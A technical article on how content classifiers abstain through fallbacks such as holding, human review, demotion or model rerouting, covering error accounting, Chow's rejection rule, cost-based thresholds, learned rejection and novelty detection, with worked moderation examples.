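# Abstaining with a fixed-payoff fallback: content classifiers facing novel inputs

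## How a content classifier abstains

A content classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of content, such as a post, an image or a request to a chatbot, is to break a rule. Platforms use these scores to act on far more material than people could read. The simplest systems must either allow or block every item, even when the score carries almost no information. Classification with abstention adds a third action, a fallback such as holding the item, sending it to a person or giving a standard safe reply. The system abstains by taking this fallback when the score is indecisive or when the input is novel (out-of-distribution), meaning unlike the training data.

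Much of the theory assumes that the fallback has the same known value for every input. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) states this known-payoff assumption very cleanly. In each round, the learner sees one input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The bounds are asymmetric because one action can do unlimited damage but rarely does unlimited good. If abstaining really is worth 0 every time, it reliably limits the loss, and the remaining problem is when to use it. In moderation, abstaining is a less reliable limit because every fallback has some downside for someone, and how much usually depends on the item. Whether abstaining reduces harm across a whole system therefore depends on what happens to an item after the classifier sets it aside.

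### One post, three actions

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, built a small model of the pipeline that platforms use. A detector trained on English hate speech gives each post a risk score between 0 and 1. The system allows posts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 (the equivalent of a block here), and sends the rest to human review. Using 738 English posts, the researchers chose the two cut-offs that sent the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The review band covers most of the scale, but only 13.8% of the English test posts fell into it because most scores were close to 0 or 1.

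One hateful post in the test set describes people with mental health problems as a source of entertainment. The English version scored below the lower cut-off, so the system allowed it. The researchers had also prepared a version of every post that mixes Tamil and English. That version of this post scored in the middle band, so the system sent it to a reviewer, who could still block it.

In both cases, the classifier produced only a number. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same separation at full scale. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that the social network Bluesky uses a commercial image classifier that returns 128 scores for each picture and an open-source rule engine that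 converts them into labels. "The classifier abstains" is shorthand for what this second layer does with the score. An operator can therefore change the fallback, or widen the range of scores that triggers it, without retraining the classifier.

### The main fallbacks and who pays for them

Holding an item keeps it out of sight until somebody approves it. YouTube keeps a channel's held comments in the owner's account for up to 60 days and shows them in public only if the owner approves them, according to its *Learn about comment settings*. It holds potentially inappropriate comments by default, according to *Learn about comments that aren’t showing or have been removed*. Twitch, the live-streaming site, withholds suspect chat messages until a moderator approves or denies them. The audience is safe in the meantime, so the payoff for them is close to known. The delay mostly harms the author,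 though the channel owner or moderator has to do the checking. The harm varies a lot, because a comment under an old video loses little by waiting a day, whereas a chat message approved ten minutes late is worthless. If the owner never reviews a held comment, the hold has the same effect as a block.

Sending the item to a person takes up a reviewer's time and leaves the author waiting for an unknown period. Meta orders its review queue by severity, by how quickly the content is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules, so a mild post with few readers can wait behind nearly everything else. The platform decides separately whether the post stays visible during the wait, and if it does, the audience is exposed to any harm it does. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) note in *Knowing When to Escalate* that a comment about a cultural practice may look offensive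 to a moderator who does not know the context.

The reviewer may also be a language model. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, published by The Decoder and citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta shifted roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models in 2025. Meta claims that these models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies, but one insider says that they still remove harmless content and that there is too little oversight. Either way, a payoff estimated for "send to review" before the change may not hold after it.

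A platform can compromise between allowing and blocking an item by showing it with reduced reach or a label. Meta's enforcement system can demote a post, and TikTok's *Content moderation* describes keeping some videos out of the For You feed, where the app recommends content. TikTok does this to material it has judged unsuitable for a general audience, which is a decision about the content. Demotion counts as a fallback only when a platform uses it because the classifier's score was indecisive. The author loses readers, and those who remain are still exposed to any harm the post does. This fallback fits the known-payoff assumption worst. If demotion removes nine in ten views, harm falls by roughly the same factor, but the original harm is unknown, and a tenth of the harm from a catastrophic post may exceed all the harm from a rude one.

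For chatbots the usual fallback is a refusal or a standard reply. The harm side of the payoff is nearly fixed, since the user receives the same harmless text whatever the request was. The user bears the whole loss, which ranges from nothing (the request was idle or malicious) to substantial (a clinician needed the answer). Sometimes the user is also charged money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model produces any output.

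Passing a blocked request to another model is milder than refusing it outright. When a safety classifier fires on a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system reroutes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the classifier blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The user gets a weaker answer, and how much weaker depends on the question. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic shows a notice, labels the reply with the model that wrote it and bills that reply separately. The second model's own safeguards can block the request again. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described an outcry over an earlier safeguard that weakened Fable's help with developing frontier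 language models without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible switch. Hiding a fallback makes it worse for users, because they cannot rephrase, appeal or go elsewhere if they don't know it has happened.

### Counting the errors

The errors that matter are misses, where the classifier allows harmful content, and false alarms, where it blocks or flags harmless content. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 posts in a three-action system. A hundred of the posts are harmful, so the prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, is 10%.

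| | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 (misses) | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 728 | 12 (false alarms) | 160 | 900 |
| Total | 748 | 52 | 200 | 1,000 |

The classifier decides 800 of the 1,000 posts itself, a coverage of 80%. It makes 32 errors on those 800, so its selective risk, the error rate on the items it decides, is 4%.

The miss rate depends on which posts are in the denominator. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues divide the hateful posts that the system allows by all hateful posts, including those in review. By that definition, the table's miss rate is 20 out of 100. But the classifier allowed 20 of the 60 harmful posts that it decided itself, or a third. The first rate can fall just because more harmful posts go to review, even before reviewers have caught any of them.

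Which posts end up in that column usually depends on confidence, the score a model gives its own decision. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, measures confidence in two ways. One is the probability the model assigns to its answer. For example, if the probability of "flag" is 0.03, the answer is "do not flag" with a confidence of 0.97. The other is a confidence rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when prompted.

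Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In a calibrated model, about 90% of the decisions made at a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of decisions in it.

Better calibration doesn't always change which posts a classifier abstains on. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides the model's log-odds by one constant, which pulls overconfident scores towards the middle but keeps their order. An operator who sends the least confident tenth of posts to review will therefore send the same posts before and after scaling. Abstention works best when the model's errors are among its least confident predictions, and Hu found that models differ in how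 well their confidence ranks errors this way. The ranking can also fail on the posts that most need human judgment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be higher where human annotators disagree more.

### Three kinds of novelty

A familiar harm can appear in a new form, as in the Tamil-English posts, or in the changing slang and coded language for drug sales that Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists as continuing problems. The change of form alone altered the system's action on about 27% of the paired posts that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested. Between the English and Tamil-English versions, the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and false flags on harmless posts rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. The share of hateful posts allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, mostly because posts that the system had wrongly allowed in English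 went to review. The fallback therefore worked in part, even though nobody had tuned it for these inputs, but people who write in mixed languages faced more delays and wrongful flags.

Some harms are absent from the training data. Guard models, which developers train to judge whether prompts or replies are unsafe, offer a close example. One of them, ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers four types of harm, and in Hu's tests it missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark that covers a much broader range. The middle band may not help with such harms. If nothing in training connected a kind of harm with a high score, a post of that kind can score as low as a harmless one, and the system will allow it without abstaining.

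Adversaries shape their inputs to get past the classifier. Anthropic describes sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous biology tasks as ordinary research. Such an input is new because the training data contained no such disguise, but the adversary has made it look familiar. A detector that flags unusual inputs may therefore miss it.

These differences are a problem for any single measure of novelty. Liaw and Plaut use distance from familiar inputs and assume that inputs close together have similar payoffs. An example from Meta challenges this assumption if distance means visual or verbal similarity. One image carries a false headline about public health. A screenshot of it, with a computer's menu bar across the top, looks different but deserves the same treatment. A third image looks almost identical to the first two, but two small wording changes make its headline true, so removing it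 would be a false alarm. A better measure of distance might separate these cases, but it would have to track meaning, which is much of what the classifier was supposed to learn.

### Why a lower selective risk can leave the harm where it was

Selective risk covers only the items that the classifier kept. The error rate over all items, the system error, also includes what happens to the rest:

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate at the fallback

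If reviewers handle the 200 posts in the table's fallback column and get 10% of them wrong, the system error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 5.2%. Suppose the operator then requires more confidence before the classifier acts, which lowers coverage to 60% and halves the selective risk to 2%. If the reviewers' error rate stays at 10%, the system error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, which is again 5.2%, because the reviewers make 20 errors on the additional 200 posts, as many as the classifier made. If the doubled queue raises the reviewers' error rate to 12%, the system error rises to 6.0%, while the selective risk stays at 2%.

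Sending a group of items to the fallback lowers the system error only if the fallback makes fewer errors on those items than the classifier would have. A reviewer's average accuracy isn't enough to show this, because the items sent to the fallback are the hard ones.

A system can avoid every automatic error by deciding nothing. One detector in the Tamil-English study, HateBERT used without further training, sent every post to review, so it missed no hateful posts and flagged no harmless ones. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried a more useful rule, which sends a post to review whenever its English and mixed-language versions receive different actions. On the mixed-language posts, this cut the share of hateful posts allowed from 1.1% to 0.3% and false flags from 10.4% to 4.6%, but raised the review rate from 29.7% to 35.5%. Those figures leave out errors made during review, which is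 equivalent to setting the last term of the formula to zero. That term can be big on a large platform. Meta reported about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, examined one of its programs after a request in October 2021. A fallback used for 1% of those attempts would receive about a million items a day.

Even the system error only counts mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose no reviewer ever reaches the same 200 posts. If they stay visible, the 40 harmful ones become errors and the system error is 7.2%. If the platform holds them indefinitely, the 160 harmless ones become errors and the system error is 19.2%, so counting mistakes favours leaving the posts up. Hu instead counts one miss as λ false alarms, where λ is a weight that no classifier can supply. At λ = 10, holding the posts is better, because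 the weighted total for the whole system is 372 with the posts on hold and 612 with them visible. The two options break even at λ = 4.

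## When a fallback with a fixed payoff is the best choice

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from machines that read bank cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, designed a machine to identify characters printed in magnetic ink, which could be ambiguous because of worn printing or electrical noise. It had one channel for each possible character and a "rejection channel", and it chose whichever decision had the smallest expected loss, including rejection. In 1970 he restated the rule more simply and worked out how many correct readings a machine gives up when it rejects. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both of Chow's papers.

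Abstaining is the best choice when its fixed payoff is higher than the average payoff from deciding. Suppose a classifier earns +1 for a right decision, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and let q be the probability that its preferred decision is right. Deciding then earns q − 4(1 − q) on average, or 5q − 4. This is above 0 only when q exceeds 0.8, so the classifier should abstain when q is below 0.8. At q = 0.7, its decisions would usually be right, but deciding would still lose 0.5 per item on average.

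Chow wrote the general version in terms of costs. Let W_e be the cost of an error, W_r the cost of a rejection and W_c the cost of a correct decision (a gain counts as a negative cost). The machine should reject an item when the probability of the likeliest class is below 1 − t, where

t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

The payoffs above correspond to losses of 4, 0 and −1, so t is 1/5 and the cut-off is again 0.8. With only two classes, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the machine never rejects once t reaches one half, because even a coin toss would do at least as well as the fallback on average.

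Each item the classifier decides has at most a probability t of being wrong, so the classifier's selective risk also can't exceed t, which is 20% in this example. The risk is usually well below t because many items are easy.

The threshold t also determines how many correct decisions are lost for each error avoided. Items right at the cut-off are wrong with probability t, so rejecting another 100 of them at t = 0.2 removes about 20 errors and gives up about 80 correct decisions. A stricter operator sets a lower t, so each further rejection removes fewer errors. In one of Chow's examples, two equally common classes overlap over part of their range, and within the overlap one class is twice as likely as the other. A machine that never rejects gets 12.5% of items wrong. To avoid those errors, it must reject the whole overlap, which is 37.5% of items, including the two thirds of them it would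 have classified correctly.

### Two thresholds for moderation

A single cut-off on confidence works when all errors cost the same. In moderation, a miss usually costs more than a false alarm, so it matters which way the classifier is leaning. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and c the flat cost of the fallback. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs of the three actions are:

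- allow: pM
- block: (1 − p)F
- fallback: c

The fallback has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above c/M, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − c/F, so it is the best action when p is between those two values. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives more general formulas, in which using the fallback on a harmful item and using it on a harmless one can have different losses. The formulas reduce to these two thresholds when those losses are equal.

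The zone between the thresholds disappears if the fallback's loss is too large. Without a fallback, the operator should allow posts up to p = F/(M + F) and block them above it. At that point, allowing and blocking have the same expected loss, MF/(M + F). This is the highest expected loss under that rule, so a fallback whose loss is at least as large never improves on it.

With M = 10 and F = 1, so that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the thresholds are:

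| Cost of the fallback | Allow | Use the fallback | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | p below 0.02 | p from 0.02 to 0.8 | p above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | p below 0.05 | p from 0.05 to 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| 0.91 or more | p below 0.09 | never | p above 0.09 |

For a post with a 30% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 3 if the system allows it, 0.7 if it blocks it, and 0.2 if it uses a fallback with c = 0.2. Without the fallback, the system would block every post whose probability of harm is above 0.09, including this one, which has a 70% chance of being harmless. Over most of its range, the fallback therefore replaces a block and spares harmless posts. It replaces a decision to allow only when the probability of harm is between 0.02 and 0.09. Posts in that range could still make up most of those sent to the fallback, since most posts on a typical platform are harmless and score near zero.

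When the loss from using the fallback, c, rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the upper threshold falls by 0.3 and the lower one rises by only 0.03, so the main effect is more blocking.

Minimising cost directly requires values for M, F and c, as *MOBA* (2019) points out in proposing an abstention model for problems with unequal costs. Few platforms could state the cost of a miss in the same units as an hour's delay, but they can set a target for errors instead. In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, Franc and Prusa compared Chow's cost model with one that fixes the selective risk and decides as many items as possible. They proved that the two share the same class of optimal strategies and gave a formula linking the target risk to the cost of rejection. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids specifying costs by capping the share of each class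 that the system may reject.

Choosing a target still involves weighing reviews, false alarms and misses against each other, because any pair of thresholds implies relative penalties for them. If the scores in the Tamil-English study were true probabilities and every review carried the same penalty, its cut-offs of 0.031 and 0.80 would be optimal for an operator who considers a review a fifth as bad as a false alarm and a miss about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who finds those ratios absurd should move the thresholds.

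### Learning when to abstain along with the classifier

So far, the rule has applied thresholds to the scores of a finished classifier. If the scores are the true probabilities, no other rule based on the same inputs does better. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, object that a classifier chosen from a limited family of functions may not produce such scores. For instance, a linear classifier draws one straight boundary and uses distance from it as the measure of confidence, but the items it should hand over may be far from that boundary.

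Their illustration uses a single input variable and is easy to adapt to moderation. In the adapted version, a crude classifier counts hostile words. Posts with six or more are harmful, posts with one to five are harmless banter, and 40% of posts with none are coded threats. If all errors are equally bad, the best single cut-off is between five and six words. Among the posts it allows, the classifier is then most confident about those with no hostile words, because they are furthest from the cut-off, yet it gets 40% of them wrong. Raising a confidence threshold would therefore send all the banter to the fallback before any of the coded threats. A separate rule that abstains when there are no hostile words would solve the problem.

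This objection is to the scores and doesn't affect Chow's reasoning. A model that correctly assigned p = 0.4 to posts with no hostile words would abstain on them under the ordinary rule. The objection therefore matters more the further a classifier's scores are from true probabilities. It probably matters less for a large neural network than for a linear model, though a network's scores can be wrong too.

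Cortes and colleagues train two functions together. One, h, decides, and the other, r, makes the system abstain when r(x) is zero or less. A wrong decision costs 1 and abstaining costs c. The total cost jumps whenever an item crosses a boundary, which makes it hard to minimise by computer. They therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a convex function that is never below the true cost and that standard optimisers can handle. For an item x with label y, which is +1 or −1, one of their surrogates is

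max( 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 )

The first term is large when the system accepts an item that h gets wrong. The second is large when the system abstains, and it scales with the penalty for abstaining. The researchers proved that, if training could search every possible function, minimising this surrogate would produce the same actions as Chow's rule.

They then compared joint training with an established confidence-based method on seven standard datasets, none of which concerns moderation. With c = 0.25, joint training had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, joint training reduced the average loss from 0.158 to 0.043. When they made the confidence-based method reject the same share of items on that dataset as joint training did, it still got 13.5% of its remaining decisions wrong, compared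 with 3.0% for joint training.

On another dataset, pima, joint training cut the cost partly by raising the share of rejected items from 5.5% to 70%. That rejection rate is right if every rejection costs 0.25, but few moderation teams could take on that much extra work at the same cost per item.

Moderation often involves more than two classes, such as separate labels for harassment, fraud and self-harm. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes a design by Mozannar and Sontag that treats "abstain" as one more class with its own score and abstains when that score is the highest. In effect, training uses every item twice, once towards its true label with a weight of 1 and once towards "abstain" with a weight of 1 − c. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a flexible enough model learns scores that rank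 the classes by their probabilities and rank "abstain" as if its probability were 1 − c. The system therefore abstains exactly when every class has a probability below 1 − c, which is Chow's rule.

Later work has mostly improved the guarantees. The early multi-class surrogate losses were Bayes-consistent, meaning that a model that minimises the surrogate over all possible functions also minimises the true loss. This guarantees little for a particular network whose training stops short of the minimum. Mao and colleagues proved bounds for specific families of models. The bounds limit how far a model's true loss can be from the best in its family, based on how far its surrogate loss is from the family's best surrogate loss, with a correction for what the family cannot represent.

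They also proposed a two-stage version, which trains the classifier first, then learns when to abstain. It consistently beat the single-stage cross-entropy losses on three image datasets. This suggests that the benefit comes from learning a separate rule for abstaining, and that the two parts don't have to be trained together.

That is convenient for a platform that buys its classifier or can't retrain it. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) studies this situation for models that generate text. People had to judge whether each output was acceptable, and those judgments could not be reused for the next model. Moderation is easier in this respect because the label "harmful" describes the post, so it can be compared with any later classifier's decision.

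However, a learned rule is harder to adjust. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), changing the cost of rejection usually means retraining the part that rejects. If review costs double, an operator using Chow's rule only has to recalculate two thresholds.

### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is correct. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that his system required the noise statistics in advance and that realistic estimates were hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* states that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

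Calibration matters more with a fixed-payoff fallback than when an operator sends the least confident tenth of posts to review, because rescaling the scores can move many posts across a fixed threshold of 0.02 or 0.8. In an example in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), a system that used its raw scores abstained too often for most fallback costs. An overconfident system instead abstains too rarely.

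With M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.2, underestimating p is worse than overestimating it. Suppose a post's true probability of harm is 0.3, so the fallback is best, with a loss of 0.2. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the system blocks the post, for an expected loss of 0.7. If it outputs 0.01, the system allows the post, for an expected loss of 3. Errors that cross the lower threshold, 0.02, therefore do the most damage, and probabilities near that threshold are also the hardest to check. Among 500 labelled posts with a 2% chance of harm each, about ten will be harmful, and chance alone will typically move that count by three in either direction.

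Chow pointed out in 1970 that an operator can calculate the error rate without labelling any items, by recording how the share of rejected items changes with the threshold. This works because correct probabilities imply how often the classifier will be wrong. Fukunaga and Kessell tested the idea in 1972 and found that the calculated error rates were too low when they had to estimate the model's parameters from data. A moderation system that estimates its misses from its own scores could underestimate them in the same way.

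If p is uncertain, an operator can work with a range instead, though the range still has to be right. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) derives a rule that minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best decision. The rule assumes that abstaining is no more harmful than either kind of mistake, after an adjustment for unequal losses. The system then decides when the whole range favours the same action and abstains otherwise. In the moderation example, a range from 0.01 to 0.3 includes the break-even point of 0.09, so the system would abstain even if its best single estimate were 0.01.

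Novel inputs make all of these estimates less reliable, because past labelled data can't show how well the scores fit new kinds of posts. Learning a separate rejection rule doesn't solve this, since a rejection function can be as wrong about an unfamiliar post as the classifier is, and the guarantees of Cortes and colleagues hold only if new items come from the same distribution as the training data. When a post and its Tamil-English version receive different actions, the two scores are unlikely to both be good estimates of p. Some systems therefore add a separate novelty score, which Chow's rule doesn't include.

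## Detecting novel inputs and bounding the loss on them

A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, regardless of how the classifier would label it. Systems need this score as well as a confidence score because some familiar items are hard to classify and some novel ones look easy.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference with a single input variable. Two classes overlap near zero, where the training data contains many examples of both, so the classifier is rightly unsure. Far from zero there is almost no training data, yet the classifier is most confident there because it extends the trend from inputs nearer zero. A confidence threshold therefore makes the classifier abstain near zero, while a novelty threshold makes it abstain far from zero.

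In moderation, a remark that could be either banter or an insult belongs in the middle, and it would stay just as ambiguous if annotators labelled another thousand similar remarks. A post written in a code that no annotator has seen belongs at the edge, and labelling a few hundred such posts might make them easy to classify.

Confidence can also be misleading when live traffic includes a class that the training data lacked. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it knows, so the missing class's share goes to the others. Suppose a post has a 90% chance of being a new kind of scam, a 9% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of being harassment. A perfect classifier trained only on harmless and harassing posts would call it harmless with 90% confidence. It would give the same output for a post with a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being harassment, so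 no confidence threshold can separate the two.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any confidence threshold there is a case in which it gives a different decision from the best rule. In one of their examples, with three known classes and one unseen class, the unseen items get clearly higher confidence than the familiar ones. Using the network's raw scores, or the gap between its two most likely classes, can fail for the same reason.

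### Combining confidence with novelty

The researchers use a single rule for both kinds of abstention. The system may abstain on a fixed share of all items. Within that limit, it should make few errors on familiar items and decide few novel ones, and the operator chooses how much weight each aim gets. Deciding a novel item counts against the system even if the decision is right.

Let e be the probability that the classifier's preferred class is wrong, assuming that the item is familiar. Let r be the density ratio, which is how common such items are among novel inputs divided by how common they are in the training data. The best rule abstains when

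(1 − c_in − c_out) × e + c_out × r > c_in

where c_in is the cost of abstaining on a familiar item and c_out is the cost of deciding a novel one. It also abstains on anything that could never have appeared in the training data. If c_out is zero, only e matters and the rule is Chow's. If the two costs add up to 1, only r matters and the rule is a pure novelty detector.

The rule requires more confidence as novelty rises. Suppose both costs are 0.1. For an item that almost never occurs among novel inputs, r is close to 0 and the system abstains when e is above 12.5%. At r = 0.5, it abstains when e is above 6.25%. When r is above 1, it abstains however confident the classifier is.

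The two terms are added, so either kind of doubt can trigger the fallback alone. SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies a confidence score by a transformed novelty score. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the best rule doesn't have this form, so SIRC can be suboptimal.

Abstentions on novel items use up the review budget too, although the formula seems to make them free. The researchers give each abstention a penalty, λ, which works like the fixed penalty for the fallback in Chow's rule. If a share π of the traffic is familiar, c_in is λπ, and c_out is the operator's penalty for deciding a novel item minus λ(1 − π), which accounts for abstaining on novel items. To meet a review budget, the operator adjusts λ until the system abstains on the right share of items, without retraining anything.

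### Estimating novelty

The quantity r is hard to estimate because nobody has a sample of future novel inputs. A plug-in estimator estimates e and r separately and puts both into the formula. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the errors in the two estimates bound the extra loss compared with the best rule.

The first version of their estimator uses only the original training data and substitutes an existing novelty score for r. Many such scores use an item's embedding, the list of numbers a network computes before its decision. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe two common ones. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an item's embedding to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training item. Narasimhan and colleagues used the size of the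 embedding and the residual score, which measures the part of the embedding that the main patterns in the training data don't account for.

The second version also needs an unlabelled sample of live traffic, which a platform would have in abundance. The researchers train an extra output to tell training items from live ones, which gives an estimate of how much commoner an item is in live traffic than in training. Most live traffic may be familiar, so they then correct for that share:

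r = (live-to-training ratio − familiar share) / (1 − familiar share)

If 90% of the traffic is familiar and an item is 1.9 times as common in traffic as in training, r is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.1, or 10. The correction magnifies errors in the ratio tenfold, so if the true ratio is 1.8, r is 9. The familiar share also has to be estimated, using a set of items known to be familiar.

All the experiments used images. The main ones trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and took half of their test images from elsewhere. The risk was the sum of 0.75 for each novel image the system classified and 0.25 for each familiar image it misclassified, divided by the number of images it classified. The table gives the area under the curve of this risk across all abstention rates, so lower is better.

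| Method | House numbers | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.344 |
| SIRC, residual score | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| Combined rule, residual score | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.264 |
| Combined rule, live sample with the same novelty as the test | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
| Combined rule, live sample with different novelty | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.292 |

SIRC and the combined rule in the third row used the same confidence and novelty scores, so the improvement comes from how the rule combines them. The effects of the live samples were more mixed. When the novel images in the sample came from the same source as those in the test, the result on scenes improved from 0.324 to 0.199, although only a tenth of the sample was novel. In the last row, nine tenths of the sample was novel, and those images came from a general photo collection. The result on scenes was even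 better, but the result on house numbers was worse than with confidence alone. A platform that trains its novelty detector on last month's traffic runs the same risk, since next month's novel inputs may be of a different kind.

A second set of tests used ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, and no live sample. With the residual score, the combined rule beat every other method on five of the eight sources of novel images, but was worse than confidence alone on the other three. With the size of the embedding as the novelty score, it was worse than confidence alone on all eight. The rule's performance depends on the estimate of r, which an operator can't check against novel inputs that haven't arrived yet. The tests also assumed that the operator knows what share of the traffic is familiar.

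### Scoring the chance of an error directly

Penalising every decision on a novel item makes sense when the item belongs to a class the classifier has never seen, because the classifier has no correct label for it, but makes less sense when a familiar harm appears in a new form. The detector in the Tamil-English study classified most of the mixed-language posts itself and got many of them right. A rule that treated all those decisions as failures would have sent far more posts to review.

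Heng and Soh avoid this by ignoring where an item comes from. They treat abstention as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about the item and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be how common item x is among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all rules that reject the same share of correct decisions, a threshold on the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) accepts the fewest wrong ones.

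Any score that ranks items in the same order as the ratio works equally well. Confidence does this if it equals the true probability of being right, in which case thresholding the ratio gives Chow's rule. But "right" and "wrong" now cover shifted items too, and in practice confidence is often badly calibrated, so the researchers estimate the ratio from distances. They split the labelled training items into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then measure whether a new item's embedding is closer to the first group or the second. The Δ-KNN version uses nearest neighbours, and the Δ-MDS version uses Mahalanobis distances.

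This has a weakness with very unfamiliar inputs. An item far from both groups can be about equally far from each, which gives Δ-KNN a score near zero, and whether the system then abstains depends on where the threshold is set. Heng and Soh report that their methods also did best on images from outside ImageNet's classes, so the weakness may matter less than it seems. Their main tests, though, concern covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the set of classes stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats.

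For images, they used ImageNet and six variants, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted pictures, with shifted images mixed in among ordinary ones. The classifier was a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written labels. These are the average selective risks over all coverage levels and all seven test sets:

| Score | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.4% |
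| Nearest neighbour | 9.8% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% |
| Gap between the top two raw scores | 5.7% |
| Δ-KNN plus the gap | 5.0% |

Comparing distances to right and wrong items is much better than measuring distance to the training data as a whole. But the gap between the top two raw scores, a measure from earlier work by Liang and colleagues, provides most of the improvement over confidence and needs no stored training items. Adding Δ-KNN to this gap reduces the risk by a further 0.7 percentage points. On ordinary ImageNet, adding it reduced the risk by almost nothing when the researchers used only 0.1% of the labelled images, or about one per class, and by about a quarter of a point when they used 1%.

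The one test on text was less encouraging. It used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews. On the shifted reviews, the average selective risk was 13.9% with confidence and 13.6% with the best combination, Δ-MDS plus confidence. The gain was the same 0.3 points on reviews without a shift, so the combination gave no extra protection against novelty. The ordinary distance scores did far worse than confidence, at 21.3% for nearest neighbours and 22.2% for Mahalanobis distance. For a platform that mostly moderates text, this test is more relevant than the image results, and it gives little reason to expect a large benefit from distance scores.

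### Bounding the loss at a fixed cost of abstaining

Good average performance on known test sets doesn't limit a classifier's loss on inputs that nobody anticipated. Jessica Taylor's post *Conservative classifiers* is an early statement of the idea that a classifier should act only where its training data supports the decision. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) prove a guarantee for a version of this idea. In their setting, each error incurs a loss of up to 1, each abstention incurs a fixed loss α, and the classifier sees the unlabeled test items before it chooses where to abstain.

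The method starts with a classifier that fits all the training labels. Many other classifiers in the same family usually fit them too, and any of these could be the true one. The method chooses abstentions that minimize the worst average loss on the test items across all these possibilities.

Kalai and Kanade point out that abstaining wherever the candidates disagree could mean abstaining on everything, even when the test data is just like the training data, because almost any item may have some candidate that disagrees. Their method instead looks at how many errors the classifier could make across the whole test set if a single candidate were correct. On familiar posts, a candidate that often disagreed with the classifier would probably have failed on some training example too, so the possible loss is small. On a thousand posts in an unfamiliar code, one candidate could disagree about all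 of them and still fit the training data perfectly. Deciding those posts risks a loss of 1,000, whereas abstaining on them gives a loss of 1,000α.

To find the worst candidate, the method retrains the classifier on the original training examples, which get a very large weight, and the test items, labeled with the opposite of what the classifier predicted. The retrained classifier fits the training data while differing from the original on as many of the remaining test items as possible. The method then adjusts the abstentions and repeats the search.

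With n training examples and n test items, the expected loss per test item is at most

α × D + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

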